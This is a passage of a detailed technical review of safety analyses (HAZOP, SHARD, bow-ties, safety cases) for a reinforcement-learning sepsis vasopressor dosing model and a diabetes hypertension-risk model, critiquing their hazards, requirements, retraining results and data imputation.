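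A team could do both kinds of analysis and connect them. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose separate HAZOPs at three levels. The system level includes the user, the hardware and data transmission. The next level covers the model's development, with nodes such as data collection and labelling, and the lowest covers the model's internal functions. They call a deviation at the lower two levels a "latent hazard", because it can do harm only through the rest of the system. They then trace the links between levels, for instance from inaccurate labels to poor accuracy to a collision.

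In these terms, the sepsis workflow belongs at the system level and the diabetes features at the development level. However, Qi and colleagues tried their method on an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock, and the user only gives the command that starts it. The single "User" node would be too coarse for a tool that gives advice, because reading a recommendation, judging it and acting on it can each go wrong separately.

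### When nobody knows the right dose

An engineer can look up the intended flow rate of a pipe. A prediction has no intended value to look up, but analysts can check it against whether the patient later develops hypertension. This check is imperfect, because treating a patient whom the tool correctly labels high-risk may prevent the hypertension and make the prediction look wrong. A recommended dose is even harder to check, because the doctor sees only what happens on the dose the patient receives, not what would have happened on another.

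Jia notes that the best strategy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis remains unclear, and that the strategies researchers have tested had quite different death rates. The team therefore had to look for deviations without an agreed account of good treatment.

The sepsis team met this problem with the guideword "early". Clinical researchers are still studying whether patients do better if they receive vasopressors sooner, so the team could not call early treatment a deviation, and it dropped the guideword. That seems right for the drug itself, but the tables mark "early" as not applicable for every activity, including several that this question does not affect. For example, a nurse could act on the doctor's first dose before the final decision, which would be too early regardless of when treatment should start.

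The team kept "late", even though the same dispute might seem to rule it out. This was possible because many of the delays it had in mind, such as those caused by an overworked nurse or a slow blood test, are relative to the workflow. The team could have kept "early" for the same reason.

The team also decided that "commission" did not apply to the model's recommendation. The model always chooses one of five vasopressor options, including none, so the team counts recommending the drug for a patient who does not need it as an incorrect dose. This is a sensible way to avoid counting one error twice, but it means the summary table lists only mistakes by a nurse or a doctor as causes of "unnecessary vasopressor administered". Someone who looked up that hazard would not learn that the model could also cause it.

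For changes in dose, the team did state an intent for the model: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice". The team took its data on that practice from a large hospital database. Yet Jia and colleagues justify using a model partly by citing evidence that current practice with fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal. If the intent were for the model to recommend whatever a clinician would give, every improvement on current practice would count as a deviation.

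The analysts largely avoid this contradiction by using clinicians' practice as the standard for only one property of the advice, how quickly the dose changes. Clinicians normally change vasopressor doses gradually because a sudden change can send blood pressure dangerously up or down. That is a good reason to copy them in this respect, even if their choice of dose could be better. The model can still recommend a different dose from the one a clinician would choose, as long as the dose changes gradually.

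The requirement is still vague because it does not define how close is close enough. It also compares how often sudden changes happen but does not account for which patients they happen to. A clinician may raise a dose sharply because the patient has collapsed. A model that matched clinicians' overall rate but made its sharp changes in stable patients would be much more dangerous. The database would be only a partial guide here because, as Jia points out, it contains what clinicians did and not necessarily what they were thinking.

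The same difficulty affects the plan to count negative consultations, because someone has to decide which dose was correct before evaluators can say that a doctor abandoned it for an incorrect one. A panel of specialists could decide, but the trial would then measure agreement with the panel, and a model that improved on current practice might score badly.

### One node, three statements of intent

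The wording of the intent also determines which deviations a team will find. The following example is invented, and its statements of intent are not taken from the sepsis study. It applies the guideword "incorrect" to the node "model recommends a vasopressor dose" at three levels.

In the real model, Jia and colleagues divided vasopressor doses into no drug and four ranges, with medians of 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The model works in four-hour steps, which Jia says is not necessarily the "right" length. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, and nurses adjust the dose as needed, so a lot can change between steps.

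| Level | Design intent | What "incorrect" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The output itself | From the data it receives, the model recommends a dose without a sudden change that clinicians would rarely make | The model recommends going from no drug straight to the highest range |
| The doctor's use of the output | The doctor checks the recommendation against the patient's condition and current dose before deciding whether to follow it | The doctor follows the recommendation without checking the current dose |
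| The effect on the patient | The patient's blood pressure becomes high enough to supply the organs, and the treatment does no harm | The patient's blood pressure ends up too low or too high |

A deviation at one level does not necessarily cause one at the next. For example, if the model recommends a jump from no drug to a dose of 0.786, its output is incorrect. But a doctor who notices and rejects the recommendation has used the tool as intended, and the error does not harm the patient.

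The reverse can also happen. Suppose the record shows a dose of 0.04, but a nurse has since raised it to 0.27 because the patient's blood pressure was falling. The model, working from the record, recommends 0.135, which looks like a small increase and meets the intent for the output. The doctor accepts it without looking at the pump, suddenly halving the patient's dose. A team that had written only the first intent would find nothing wrong with this node, although it might find the outdated record if it also analysed the step where staff enter the data.

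In a third case, the model recommends a modest dose increase, the doctor checks everything and agrees, and the patient's blood pressure still falls too low. This is a deviation only at the level of the patient. The dose may have been too small, or the infection may have worsened and no dose would have been enough. The patient's blood pressure matters far more than the model's recommendation, but it doesn't reliably show which step went wrong. The recommendation is much easier to test, since developers can run the model on thousands of old records and count the jumps in the recommended dose.

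Analysts can most easily forget the middle level, because it describes neither the software nor the patient. For this level, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests that when an AI system gives information to a person, analysts should ask whether that person intends to use it as the designer intended, and consider "use, misuse, abuse, disuse". They should look at failures in the machine's output separately.

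For the sepsis model, accepting every recommended dose unchecked would be misuse, and ignoring every recommendation would be disuse. Disuse is easy to miss in a search for hazards, because a doctor who ignores the model treats patients as they would without it. But if current practice is as far from ideal as the case for the model assumes, ignoring it would deprive some patients of the benefit of better advice.

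## What did the sepsis dosing study find, and how did it change the model?

The first version of the sepsis model often recommended a very large change in dose from one four-hour step to the next. In a test on the records of 2,160 patients, it did this at least once for 35% of them, whereas the clinicians who treated those patients did so for only 3%. Jia and colleagues changed and retrained the model, which reduced the figure to 8%. They concluded that the new version met their safety requirement, but this is open to doubt because the requirement contains no number.

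### Six hazards

The published analysis covers only vasopressors, although the model also recommends intravenous fluid. The team used the SHARD guidewords to identify six hazards, all of which concern what the patient receives. The effects and ratings below come from the full worksheets in Jia's thesis. The ratings follow the NHS standard DCB0160, whose scale runs from minor through significant, considerable and major to catastrophic.

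| Guideword | Hazard | Possible effects | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no vasopressor | Blood pressure stays too low | Considerable |
| Commission | The patient receives a vasopressor unnecessarily | Irregular heartbeat | Considerable |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor | Adverse reaction to the drug | Major or considerable |
| Incorrect | A single dose is wrong | Unspecified danger to the patient | Considerable |
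| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next | After a drop: very low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure or heart attack. After a rise: high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat, stroke, raised pressure in the skull or fluid in the lungs | Major or considerable |
| Late | The patient receives the vasopressor late | Blood pressure stays too low, and the risk of death may rise | Considerable |

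The worksheets rate severity but not likelihood, so they don't rank the hazards by risk. The sudden change and the wrong vasopressor share the highest severity rating. The team did not think the model could cause a patient to receive the wrong vasopressor, because it recommends an amount equivalent to a dose of noradrenaline and leaves the choice of drug to the doctor. That left the sudden change as the most severe hazard the model could contribute to, and the rest of the study concentrates on it.

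Distinguishing a sudden change in dose from a wrong single dose was also useful, because a high dose may suit a patient who is already receiving nearly that much but be dangerous for one who has had none. Someone checking the model's recommendations one at a time would miss that danger.

### Nineteen causes of a sudden change

As is usual in SHARD, the team worked backwards from each hazard. To explain a sudden drop in dose, for example, it started with the last step, in which the nurse gives the drug. The line could have kinked at that step, or the doctor could have ordered the drop at the previous one, perhaps because the model recommended it. The model may have done so because of a design flaw or because someone had entered another patient's data. The laboratory may also have sent another patient's results.

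This produced 19 causes for the sudden change. Five involve decisions and actions by doctors and nurses, such as a doctor accepting a sharp change the model recommends. The other 14 fall into three groups.

| Group | Causes |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The line kinks; the pump fails; the line comes away from the tube in the patient's vein; the syringe or bag contains only saline because nobody added the drug |
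| Model design | The inputs don't describe the patient well enough; the reward function is too coarse; the cost function is unsuitable; the developers have not found the best settings; the training data are unsuitable |
| Input data | The software corrupts the data; someone enters another patient's data; someone enters wrong values, for example in the wrong units; the laboratory sends another patient's results; the laboratory sends incorrect results |

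Jia's full worksheets list the causes of sudden drops and sudden rises separately, 21 in all. The published summary merges two pairs of causes to reach 19 and loses some useful detail. All four equipment causes were listed only for drops, because each stops the drug from reaching the patient. A hospital worried about sudden rises would need to look mainly at the other groups of causes.

The five causes in the model's design are too general to explain why this model in particular would recommend sudden changes, since the worksheets list the same five for a wrong single dose. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) come closer in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, an earlier technical paper from the same project. They point out that some models of this kind choose a dose from the patient's current state alone, while clinicians raise or lower it gradually.

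### From a hazardous recommendation to six requirements

The team based its requirements for the model on the hazardous interface failure, in which the reinforcement learning agent recommends a sharp change in dose. The main requirement, R0, is that sudden changes in the recommended dose must be close to clinicians' practice. Five supporting requirements, R1 to R5, each address one of the failure's causes in the model's design.

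| Requirement | What the first model had | What the team added later |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the inputs must be sufficient to control sudden changes | 47 facts and measurements about the patient | The relative change in dose |
| R2: the reward function must recognise the desired clinical outcome | Rewards based on survival, organ failure and lactate, a substance whose level in the blood rises when organs get too little oxygen | Nothing |
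| R3: the cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour | A standard cost function with a penalty for extreme scores | A penalty for large changes in dose |
| R4: the developers must optimise the settings on separate validation data | Settings tuned by hand | Nothing |
| R5: the patients in the data must meet recognised criteria for sepsis | Patients with a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 for organ failure | Nothing |

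Requirements R1 to R3 are hard to test because they use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" without criteria for meeting them. R4 and R5 are easier to check, but a developer could comply with both and still produce a dangerous model. Jia and colleagues describe the first model as satisfying all five. They say this would in principle satisfy R0 too, but that they needed to test the trained model to be sure. The test showed sudden changes for over a third of the patients.

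The team wrote no requirements for the five input-data causes and left them to whoever designs the user interface. A good interface could reject an impossible value or display the patient's name prominently, though it would do little about a plausible but incorrect laboratory result.

The treatment of missing data also needs more attention than it received. The developers filled gaps by repeating the last recorded value, which the worksheets list as a protection against poor training data. This technique is common, but it makes an old measurement look like a new one. Pumfrey's warning about data stores that keep their last value applies here. A hospital that fills gaps the same way could give the model an outdated blood pressure as if it were current.

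### How the first model chose a dose

The team adapted a published reinforcement-learning model for sepsis. The data came from MIMIC-III, a large public database of American hospital records. They used data from 20,938 patients for training, 2,149 for tuning the settings and 2,160 for the final test.

At each step, the model scores 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Each score, called a Q-value, estimates the total future reward if the patient receives that combination now and the treatments the model recommends afterwards. The model recommends the combination with the highest score.

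The largest reward comes at the end, with 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and minus 15 if not. The earlier model had used survival in hospital, but Jia and colleagues thought that misleading because some dying patients choose to go home. Smaller rewards at each step depend on the patient's lactate level and on the SOFA score, a measure of how badly the organs are failing. The team also removed treatment duration as an input, since clinicians wouldn't stop treating someone merely because treatment had gone on for a long time.

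None of these rewards depends on how much the dose has changed. If sudden changes harm patients, the model could in theory learn this from their outcomes. But clinicians seldom make such changes, so the records contain few examples, and the model's scores for sudden changes are likely to be among its least reliable.

The 35% figure is for this adapted version, which Jia and colleagues call the "original policy". They did not report how often the published model itself recommended sudden changes.

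### The two changes to the model

First, the team added an input for the relative change in dose since the previous step. A model that chooses from the current state can then account for how the dose has been changing.

Second, it added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified notation, the new cost function is:

L = average of (T − Q)² + λ₁ × max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|D| − 0.75, 0)

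Q is the model's score for the treatment in the record, and T is the target for that score: the reward at this step plus a discounted estimate of the rewards that follow. Training reduces the gap between Q and T, so the scores gradually become consistent with the rewards in the data. The second term, which was already in the published model, discourages scores above 20 or below −20.

The third term is new. D is the model's recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose at the previous step, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The expression max(|D| − 0.75, 0) is zero when the dose rises or falls by 0.75 or less, and otherwise equals the excess over 0.75. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

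The model represents each level by the median dose in its range. Going from no drug to the highest level is therefore a change of 0.786, which exceeds the limit by 0.036 and incurs a penalty of 0.036 × λ₂. Going from no drug to the second-highest level is a change of 0.27 and incurs no penalty.

The new input also makes the model depend more on an accurate record of the previous dose, so an unrecorded pump adjustment could more easily cause an error in its output. The input-data causes covered wrong values in general, but the published worksheets contain no reassessment of those causes for the redesigned model.

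### How could the penalty affect training?

The formula is difficult to use with gradient descent, the method by which neural networks normally learn. In gradient descent, the training program works out how a tiny change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the cost, then adjusts those numbers to reduce it. But the penalty depends on the recommended dose, which depends only on which combination has the highest score (the "argmax"). A tiny change in the scores almost never alters which combination is highest, so it almost never changes the penalty.

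Suppose a patient has had no vasopressor, and the model scores the highest dose at 6.3 and no drug at 6.0. It recommends the highest dose and incurs the penalty. Lowering the first score to 6.29 changes neither the recommendation nor the penalty. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero, even though lowering the score further would eventually help. As written, the third term would have almost no influence on what the model learns.

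Jia and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this, and neither does the 2021 paper. Both describe the term as penalising the Q-values when the recommended dose changes too much, so the program may apply the penalty to the scores in a way that the formula omits. This could be checked in the team's published code. Alternatively, the new input, or simply retraining the model, may have produced most of the improvement.

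Testing each change separately would have helped to settle this, but the team reported results only for the two together. It also reported only one trained version of each model, and the outcome of this kind of training can depend on choices that seem minor. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, which examines a closely related method, urges caution about a treatment policy if a small and possibly unimportant choice greatly affects it. Training each version of the sepsis model several times would have shown how much the 35% and 8% varied.

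The developers could also have blocked sudden changes by making the software ignore any combination that would change the dose by more than the limit. This would work without retraining, but the model could then never recommend a large increase, even for a patient who had suddenly collapsed.

It is also uncertain how much the hazard analysis contributed to the redesign. The 2020 paper already contains both changes to the model and the same results for the two versions, but it doesn't mention SHARD. It bases its concern about sudden changes on clinical practice and on how quickly noradrenaline acts. The team may have done the SHARD analysis before either paper appeared, or an intensive care consultant may have raised the problem without any guidewords. In either case, the analysis listed the model's failure alongside 18 other causes of the same hazard, such as equipment faults and wrong data.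 The 2020 paper described how sudden changes could harm patients, but it considered only the model as their source.

### Results for 2,160 patients

For each patient in the test set, the team found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps, then counted the patients for whom that change was greater than 0.75. The table also includes the share of the time that each policy gave a vasopressor and its estimated reward, both from the 2020 paper.

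| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Time on a vasopressor | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The retrained model reduced the number of affected patients by 77.5%. Chance differences among patients could not plausibly explain an improvement this large. In 2020, Jia and colleagues gave the clinicians' figure as 57 patients instead of 60. The two counts should match, because the medians allow only one change above 0.75, which is 0.786, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

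The improvement may be partly due to the modified model recommending vasopressors less often, which gives it fewer opportunities to start or stop a high dose. Dividing the number of affected patients by the share of time on the drug roughly adjusts for this. The reduction is then about 64% instead of 77.5%, and the modified model's rate is about 1.8 times the clinicians' instead of 2.8 times. The adjustment is imprecise because it counts time on any dose, while a sudden change of this size involves the highest dose.

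Counting patients also hides how often the model recommended sudden changes, since a patient with ten of them counts the same as a patient with one.

No clinician used the tool in this test. At every step, the model received data from a patient whom clinicians had treated without its advice, so its recommendations never affected the data it received next. If a doctor had followed its first recommendation, the patient's blood pressure would have been different at the next step, and the model might then have recommended something else. Jia and colleagues present the work as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study and a randomised trial, neither of which they had carried out.

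### Was the requirement met?

Jia and colleagues say that the modified model meets R0. It is certainly much closer to clinicians' practice than the first version was, but 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and nobody had set a limit before the test. The model would have failed a limit of twice the clinicians' rate and just passed a limit of three times. Setting the limit beforehand would have made the result much more convincing.

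The threshold of 0.75 is also a problem because, with only five dose levels to choose from, it excludes some changes that are almost as large as those it includes. The team chose it because doctors usually regard noradrenaline doses above 0.5 as high and rarely give more than 1.0. The table shows what happens when the model recommends a lower level for a patient on the highest one, which has a median of 0.786.

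| New level (median dose) | Change | Counted and penalised? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.516 | No |
| 0.135 | 0.651 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.746 | No |
| No drug | 0.786 | Yes |

Lowering the dose from 0.786 to 0.04 cuts it by about 95%, but the change falls 0.004 short of the threshold. The reverse change multiplies the dose by nearly 20 and also falls short. Of the 20 possible moves between different levels, the test counts only the two between no drug and the highest level.

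If the penalty worked as intended, it could even have encouraged dose changes just small enough to escape it. The model could avoid the penalty for stopping a high dose by recommending the lowest dose instead, with little benefit to the patient. The published counts can't rule this out because they put every change from 0 to 0.75 in a single group, labelled "small-medium". The 2020 paper does plot the largest change for each patient, and Jia and colleagues describe the modified model's recommendations as much smoother overall. Counts at lower thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.5, would show whether changes just below the limit also became less common.

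A patient's dose could more than double without changing level, because the highest level covers doses from 0.45 to 1.005. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026) still uses coarse levels, again giving its model 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Sudden changes would be much easier to prevent if a model instead recommended small adjustments to the current dose.

The four-hour steps also complicate the comparison with clinicians. A patient may go from no drug to a high dose within one step because a nurse increased it gradually over four hours, but the records would show the same jump if the nurse had done it in a minute. Some of the 60 changes attributed to clinicians may therefore not have been sudden, in which case the true gap between clinicians and the model is larger. However, a nurse could also introduce the model's recommended change gradually, as nurses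 already do with doctors' instructions.

### The estimated cost of a safer model

The modified model, though safer, appears to have lost most of the original model's expected benefit. The team estimated the results of each policy using a simulation, fitted to the records, that predicted how patients would respond to different doses. The original model scored 3.74 points more than the clinicians and the modified model 0.91 points more, about a quarter of the original's advantage.

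These points don't measure lives saved, and the loss may not be real. The simulation learned from records in which sudden changes were rare, so it may have overestimated how well a model that made them often would perform. But a hospital deciding whether to use the tool would still want to know about the trade-off. The 2021 paper leaves these estimates out, although its stated aim is to reduce harm "without compromising its potential benefit".

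The team's other evidence of benefit is weaker. For both versions of the model, the death rate was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given doses close to the recommended ones. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommendations are good, but severity of illness is a simpler explanation for at least some of the pattern. A moderately ill patient needs no vasopressor, so the clinician gives none, the model recommends none, and the patient usually survives. High doses for a very ill patient are harder to decide, so the clinician's dose is more likely to differ from the model's, and such a patient is more likely to die whatever the dose.

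### The bow-tie diagrams

The team used two linked bow-tie diagrams to show how the causes, controls and hazards are related. Each diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers, each made up of one or more controls, lie along the lines that connect the event to its causes and consequences.

In the first diagram, the unwanted event is the model recommending a sharp change. Its causes are the five flaws in the model's design, and the barriers are choices made when designing the model, preparing the data and evaluating the trained model. The diagram has three barriers for the unsuitable cost function, two from the design and one from the evaluation. One of the design barriers is the new penalty, which the team added to the diagram after the first model failed the test.

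The second diagram centres on the sudden change that reaches the patient. The model's sharp recommendation is now one cause among several, alongside the kinked line and the other equipment failures. Hospitals already have some controls, such as the alarm on the infusion pump and nurses checking with the doctor if they are concerned. The new barrier is "interpretability", meaning information that helps the doctor understand the model's advice.

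The diagrams contain six barriers in total, but few would stop a sharp recommendation once the model was in use. Design, data preparation and evaluation make such a recommendation less likely, but they are complete before the doctor sees the screen. The pump alarm responds to a kinked line, not to the dose the doctor ordered. Staff would have to catch the recommendation themselves, with whatever help the interpretability barrier gives them.

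That help seems limited for this hazard. To find out which inputs mattered most, the team trained a random forest, a simpler model, to imitate the modified model's choices and another to imitate the clinicians'. In both, the SOFA score mattered most, and sex and readmission mattered little. The modified model relied less on SOFA than the clinicians did and more on other signs, such as the shock index, which compares heart rate with blood pressure. These results make medical sense, but the random forests predicted only whether the patient would get a vasopressor, and the team had removed all information about dose size. The resulting chart could reassure a doctor that the model uses reasonable inputs, but it could not show why the recommended dose had just risen from 0.04 to 0.786.

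### The safety case

The team drew the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into subclaims and end in evidence. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. A diamond marks any part that the team has not yet developed.

The diamonds mark two undeveloped branches, one for fluids and one for the other five vasopressor hazards. Only the sudden change has a full argument, which claims that the six barriers are diverse and effective. By comparison, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* defines four hazards for the AI Clinician, an earlier model that also recommends sepsis treatment.

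In the 2021 version, the counts of sudden changes support the claim about evaluating the model. Separate claims cover R1 to R5, but R0 has no claim of its own. Jia corrected this in the thesis later that year by giving R0 its own claim, with the counts and the charts of each patient's largest change as direct evidence. In the thesis, the estimated rewards support a separate claim about overall performance.

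The revision is an improvement, since the first model had shown that meeting R1 to R5 was not enough to meet R0. It also makes the missing limit easier to notice, because a regulator reading the new claim would find a requirement that sudden changes be close to clinicians' practice and evidence of 8% against 3%, but no rule for deciding whether the evidence meets the requirement.

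## What did the diabetes risk study find?

The published part of the diabetes study lists six ways flaws in the training data could lead the tool to misjudge a patient's risk of hypertension. Ryan Conmy and colleagues proposed mitigations for all six but tested none. They had good reason to start with the data, because a typical feature was missing most of its values.

### A needless drug or a missed heart attack

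The team named two hazards. In a false positive, the tool wrongly labels a patient high-risk, and the clinician prescribes treatment the patient doesn't need. That treatment may only be lifestyle advice, but it may also be a drug. Common drugs for hypertension can cause dizziness, headaches and coughing, and occasionally angio-oedema, a swelling under the skin that can block the airway. In a false negative, the tool labels a high-risk patient low-risk, nobody treats the condition, and the patient may have a heart attack or a stroke. In their slides, Ryan and colleagues rate the false positive "severe" and the false negative "catastrophic".

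Ryan Conmy and colleagues did not estimate how likely either hazard was. They thought it infeasible to calculate a likelihood for each patient, or an accurate one overall, because the chance of a wrong prediction differs from patient to patient and the clinician's decision may also depend on what the tool predicts about other conditions. They therefore looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage of development and use.

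That is reasonable for individual patients, but error rates for groups are much easier to get. The team could have run the model on records held out from training and counted both kinds of error for each ethnic group and each range of BMI. This would not work for a group missing from the database. For the others, it would have shown where the model was already making errors, and so which of the six deviations to deal with first.

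Some overall figures do exist, and they are worrying. Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*, describe a version of the hypertension model that combined four simpler models and was right for 95.25% of patients. They also report its Cohen's kappa, which measures how much better a model does than chance:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

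A is the accuracy and C is the accuracy expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The combined model had a kappa of 0.2183. One of its four components had an accuracy of 95.04% and a kappa of exactly 0, which is the kappa of a model that gives every patient the same answer. About 95% of the patients must therefore have been in one category.

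These figures imply that roughly 50 of every 1,000 patients belong in the smaller category. The combined model finds about 7 of them and wrongly adds about 5 others. Ozturk and colleagues don't say whether the smaller category is high-risk or low-risk. If it is high-risk, the model misses about 85% of high-risk patients. If it is low-risk, the model labels about 85% of low-risk patients as high-risk. Either way, one of the two hazards would be common. Ryan Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps in the data differently, so their version may have done better, but they published no error rates for it.

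### Guidewords for a database

The team used the standard HAZOP guidewords as "inspiration" and gave each a meaning for data flowing into training.

| Guideword | Meaning for the training data |
|---|---|
| No | A feature or set of features is missing |
| Less | There are too few examples of a feature for the model to perform well |
| More | The data over-represent something, such as one group of patients |
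| Part of | Some values are missing, and the developers have to compensate |
| Early or before | A value is out of date by the time hypertension appears |
| Late or after | The records come from so late in the disease that the feature is no longer a useful predictor |
| Instead | The model uses the wrong feature |
| Reverse | The diagnosis is the opposite of the true one |
| As well as | None |

The guide word "more" changes meaning the most when HAZOP is applied to a database instead of a pipe. Too much flow in a pipe is a fault, but a database can contain too many patients with a high BMI even if every record is correct, because people with type 2 diabetes often have a high BMI. Ryan Conmy and colleagues looked for corrupted records and also for this kind of imbalance, which a check for errors in individual records would miss.

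The paper explains the guide word "reverse" as a false positive or false negative, but those are the hazards, not flaws in the data. The slides explain it as "opposite diagnosis included", which is more useful because it prompts reviewers to look for mislabelled patients in the training data.

Ozturk and colleagues labelled patients as at high risk of developing hypertension if their blood pressure averaged more than 140/90 over seven days. Doctors commonly use 140/90 as a threshold for diagnosing hypertension, so many of these patients probably had it already. A patient whose drugs kept their blood pressure down would have been labelled low-risk. If the clinical tool used the same labels, a clinician could check many of its predictions by measuring the patient's blood pressure. The listed mitigations don't include this check.

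The guideword "as well as" could also have been useful. Some patients had many rows in the database because they had attended for many years, and the team wondered whether this would bias the model. The guideword might have prompted the team to consider these repeated patients, or features that accompany a diagnosis, such as a prescription for a blood pressure drug. The team thought of both problems anyway, in general terms, but another team that copied its list of guidewords would not have that prompt.

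### The six published rows

The published extract is supposed to cover only BMI. The last column of the table below leaves out the clinician's conversation with the patient, which the team listed in every row.

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Effect | Other mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The data include nobody from an ethnic group | Few or none of the group were patients | The developers have not properly trained or checked the model for a group with a higher genetic risk | Expert review of the database; showing the clinician similar past patients |
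| Part of | Some records have no BMI | Staff did not record BMI consistently | The method of filling gaps biases the model, which does badly for patients with a high or low BMI | Bag imputation; recording BMI in future; similar past patients |
| More | Patients with a high BMI are over-represented | Most of the patients examined had a high BMI | Predictions are less accurate for patients with a low BMI | Expert review; choosing training samples from all BMI ranges; similar past patients |
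| More | An ethnic group is over-represented | A group with a genetic disposition to hypertension dominates the data | The model over-diagnoses patients from other groups | Expert review; similar past patients |
| Early or before, and more | BMI is out of date, and patients' BMI has changed by the time of diagnosis | Staff did not update the database, or the developers sampled the wrong part of the patient's history | The model underestimates the likelihood of hypertension | Choosing records from near the diagnosis; expert review |
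| Instead | BMI is no longer the most important feature for some combinations of features | The model's performance is an outlier | The prediction is wrong | Showing the clinician which features mattered in training and for this prediction |

The accepted manuscript almost certainly reverses the cause and effect in the fourth row, so the table above swaps them. The manuscript gives over-diagnosis of other groups as the cause and the dominance of one group in the data as the effect, but a trained model's mistakes can't change who was in the data it learned from.

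The extract is about BMI, but its two rows about ethnic groups are unrelated to BMI, so it contains only four BMI deviations. It has no rows for "less", "late" or "reverse".

The missing ethnic group would be hard to notice because developers usually test a model on records from the same database. The test records would also lack that group, so the model could score well without making a prediction for anyone in it. An expert reading the database might not notice either, unless they compared it with another source, such as a census of the area.

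Ozturk and colleagues had filled in missing values, including BMI, with the average of each column. If the average BMI is 31, patients with a missing BMI are entered in the training data as 31, whether their true BMI is 45 or 21. The model then learns too little about patients with very high or very low BMIs. Bag imputation instead estimates a missing BMI from the patient's other measurements, by training many small models on random samples of the records and combining their estimates. But it can learn only from patients with a recorded BMI. If clinics mainly weigh patients who look overweight, its estimates for everyone else will tend to be too high.

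The mitigation for out-of-date BMI (the "early" deviation) could cause the deviation that the team called "late". Suppose a patient's record shows a BMI of 27, but it had risen to 34 by the time of diagnosis. The model learns to connect hypertension with a BMI of 27, so it may underestimate the risk for patients at 34, as the team expected, and overestimate it for patients who really are at 27. Choosing records from near the diagnosis would make the BMI more accurate, but the model would learn what patients look like just before a diagnosis, which is less useful if the clinician wants six months' warning.

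The row for "instead" may not describe an error. Kidney disease can raise blood pressure in a thin patient, and a good model would give BMI less weight in that case. Showing clinicians which features influenced the prediction would help them tell a sensible exception from a strange one.

### One safeguard in every row

The conversation with the patient might reveal an outdated BMI but not an unbalanced database. The conversation is a safeguard in all six rows, so if a clinic shortened its appointments and clinicians stopped asking questions, every row would lose a safeguard at once. Reading the rows separately can hide this, because each appears to have at least two safeguards. The row for "instead" would be left with only an explanation on the screen, which the same hurried clinician would have to read.

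The two rows about ethnic groups rely entirely on an expert to find the imbalance or on the clinician to make up for it. Neither row includes a change to the data or the model, or a next step if the expert finds that a group is missing. The developers could collect more records, or they could tell clinicians not to use the tool for that group, which would take little effort and work immediately.

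Ryan Conmy and colleagues accept that expert review of a database this size would be difficult and need some automation. Even with the features cut to 20, the data had about 840,000 cells. Software can easily count patients by ethnic group or reject a negative BMI, but the team had no remedy for wrong values that look plausible.

The team also recognised that records of similar past patients are confidential, so developers would have to disguise them before showing them to users. The team suggested investigating k-anonymity, which makes each record match at least k − 1 others on any details that could identify someone. With k set to 5, a woman of 52 with a BMI of 41 might become a woman in her fifties with a BMI over 35. The team was unsure whether the disguised examples would still be useful.

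Patients from small groups would probably suffer most, because their records need the most blurring to match four others. If a group is missing, there are no similar patients to show. The display could still help by warning the clinician that the closest matches are not very close. Without this warning, a tool that always showed its five nearest patients would give false reassurance. The display would also need to mark imputed values. Otherwise, a clinician might compare the patient with a past patient whose BMI was only the software's estimate.

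Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest that the clinician could also use the conversation to explore why a result is missing, and that using missing results in the prediction might require a more complex model. Asking about a missing result is a good use of the conversation, but the clinician has to know that it is missing, and wouldn't know if the software filled in a value without flagging it.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues conclude that combining imputation with a safety analysis is an effective way to identify and mitigate these risks. The table supports the claim about identifying them, although an experienced data scientist might have listed most of the problems without guidewords. There is no evidence yet that the approach mitigates the risks, because the team had chosen bag imputation before the analysis and did not report retraining the model afterwards. The sepsis team, by contrast, changed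 its model and counted the sudden doses again. The extract also covers only one of 20 features, and the analysis leaves out the data the tool receives in use.

### Later work on the same database

The group later turned from hypertension to heart attacks. In its 2024 news item *Researchers to use AI to improve diabetes care for Bradford patients*, the University of York credited Ryan with a method for finding possible biases in the data. The university said that balancing the data had helped lower the risk of incorrect diagnosis, but gave no figures and did not report that any clinic was using the tool.

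A doctoral thesis by Ozturk (2025), *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, gives more detail. It analyses a model that sorts patients with type 2 diabetes by whether their records contain a heart attack. Ozturk used SHARD instead of the HAZOP guidewords and again identified false positives and false negatives, classing both as "incorrect" and rating both high in severity. The analysis lists ten causes, including poor imputation and too few positive cases, and leads to eleven requirements for handling the data and developing the model.

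The thesis also reproduces an experiment from *Does Not Impute!*, a 2025 paper by the same group, that measured how missing values affected another heart attack model. Deleting BMI harmed the model most. Deleting creatinine, a waste product that shows how well the kidneys are working, had less effect.

| Values missing | Accuracy with BMI missing | Accuracy with creatinine missing |
|---|---|---|
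| 0% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
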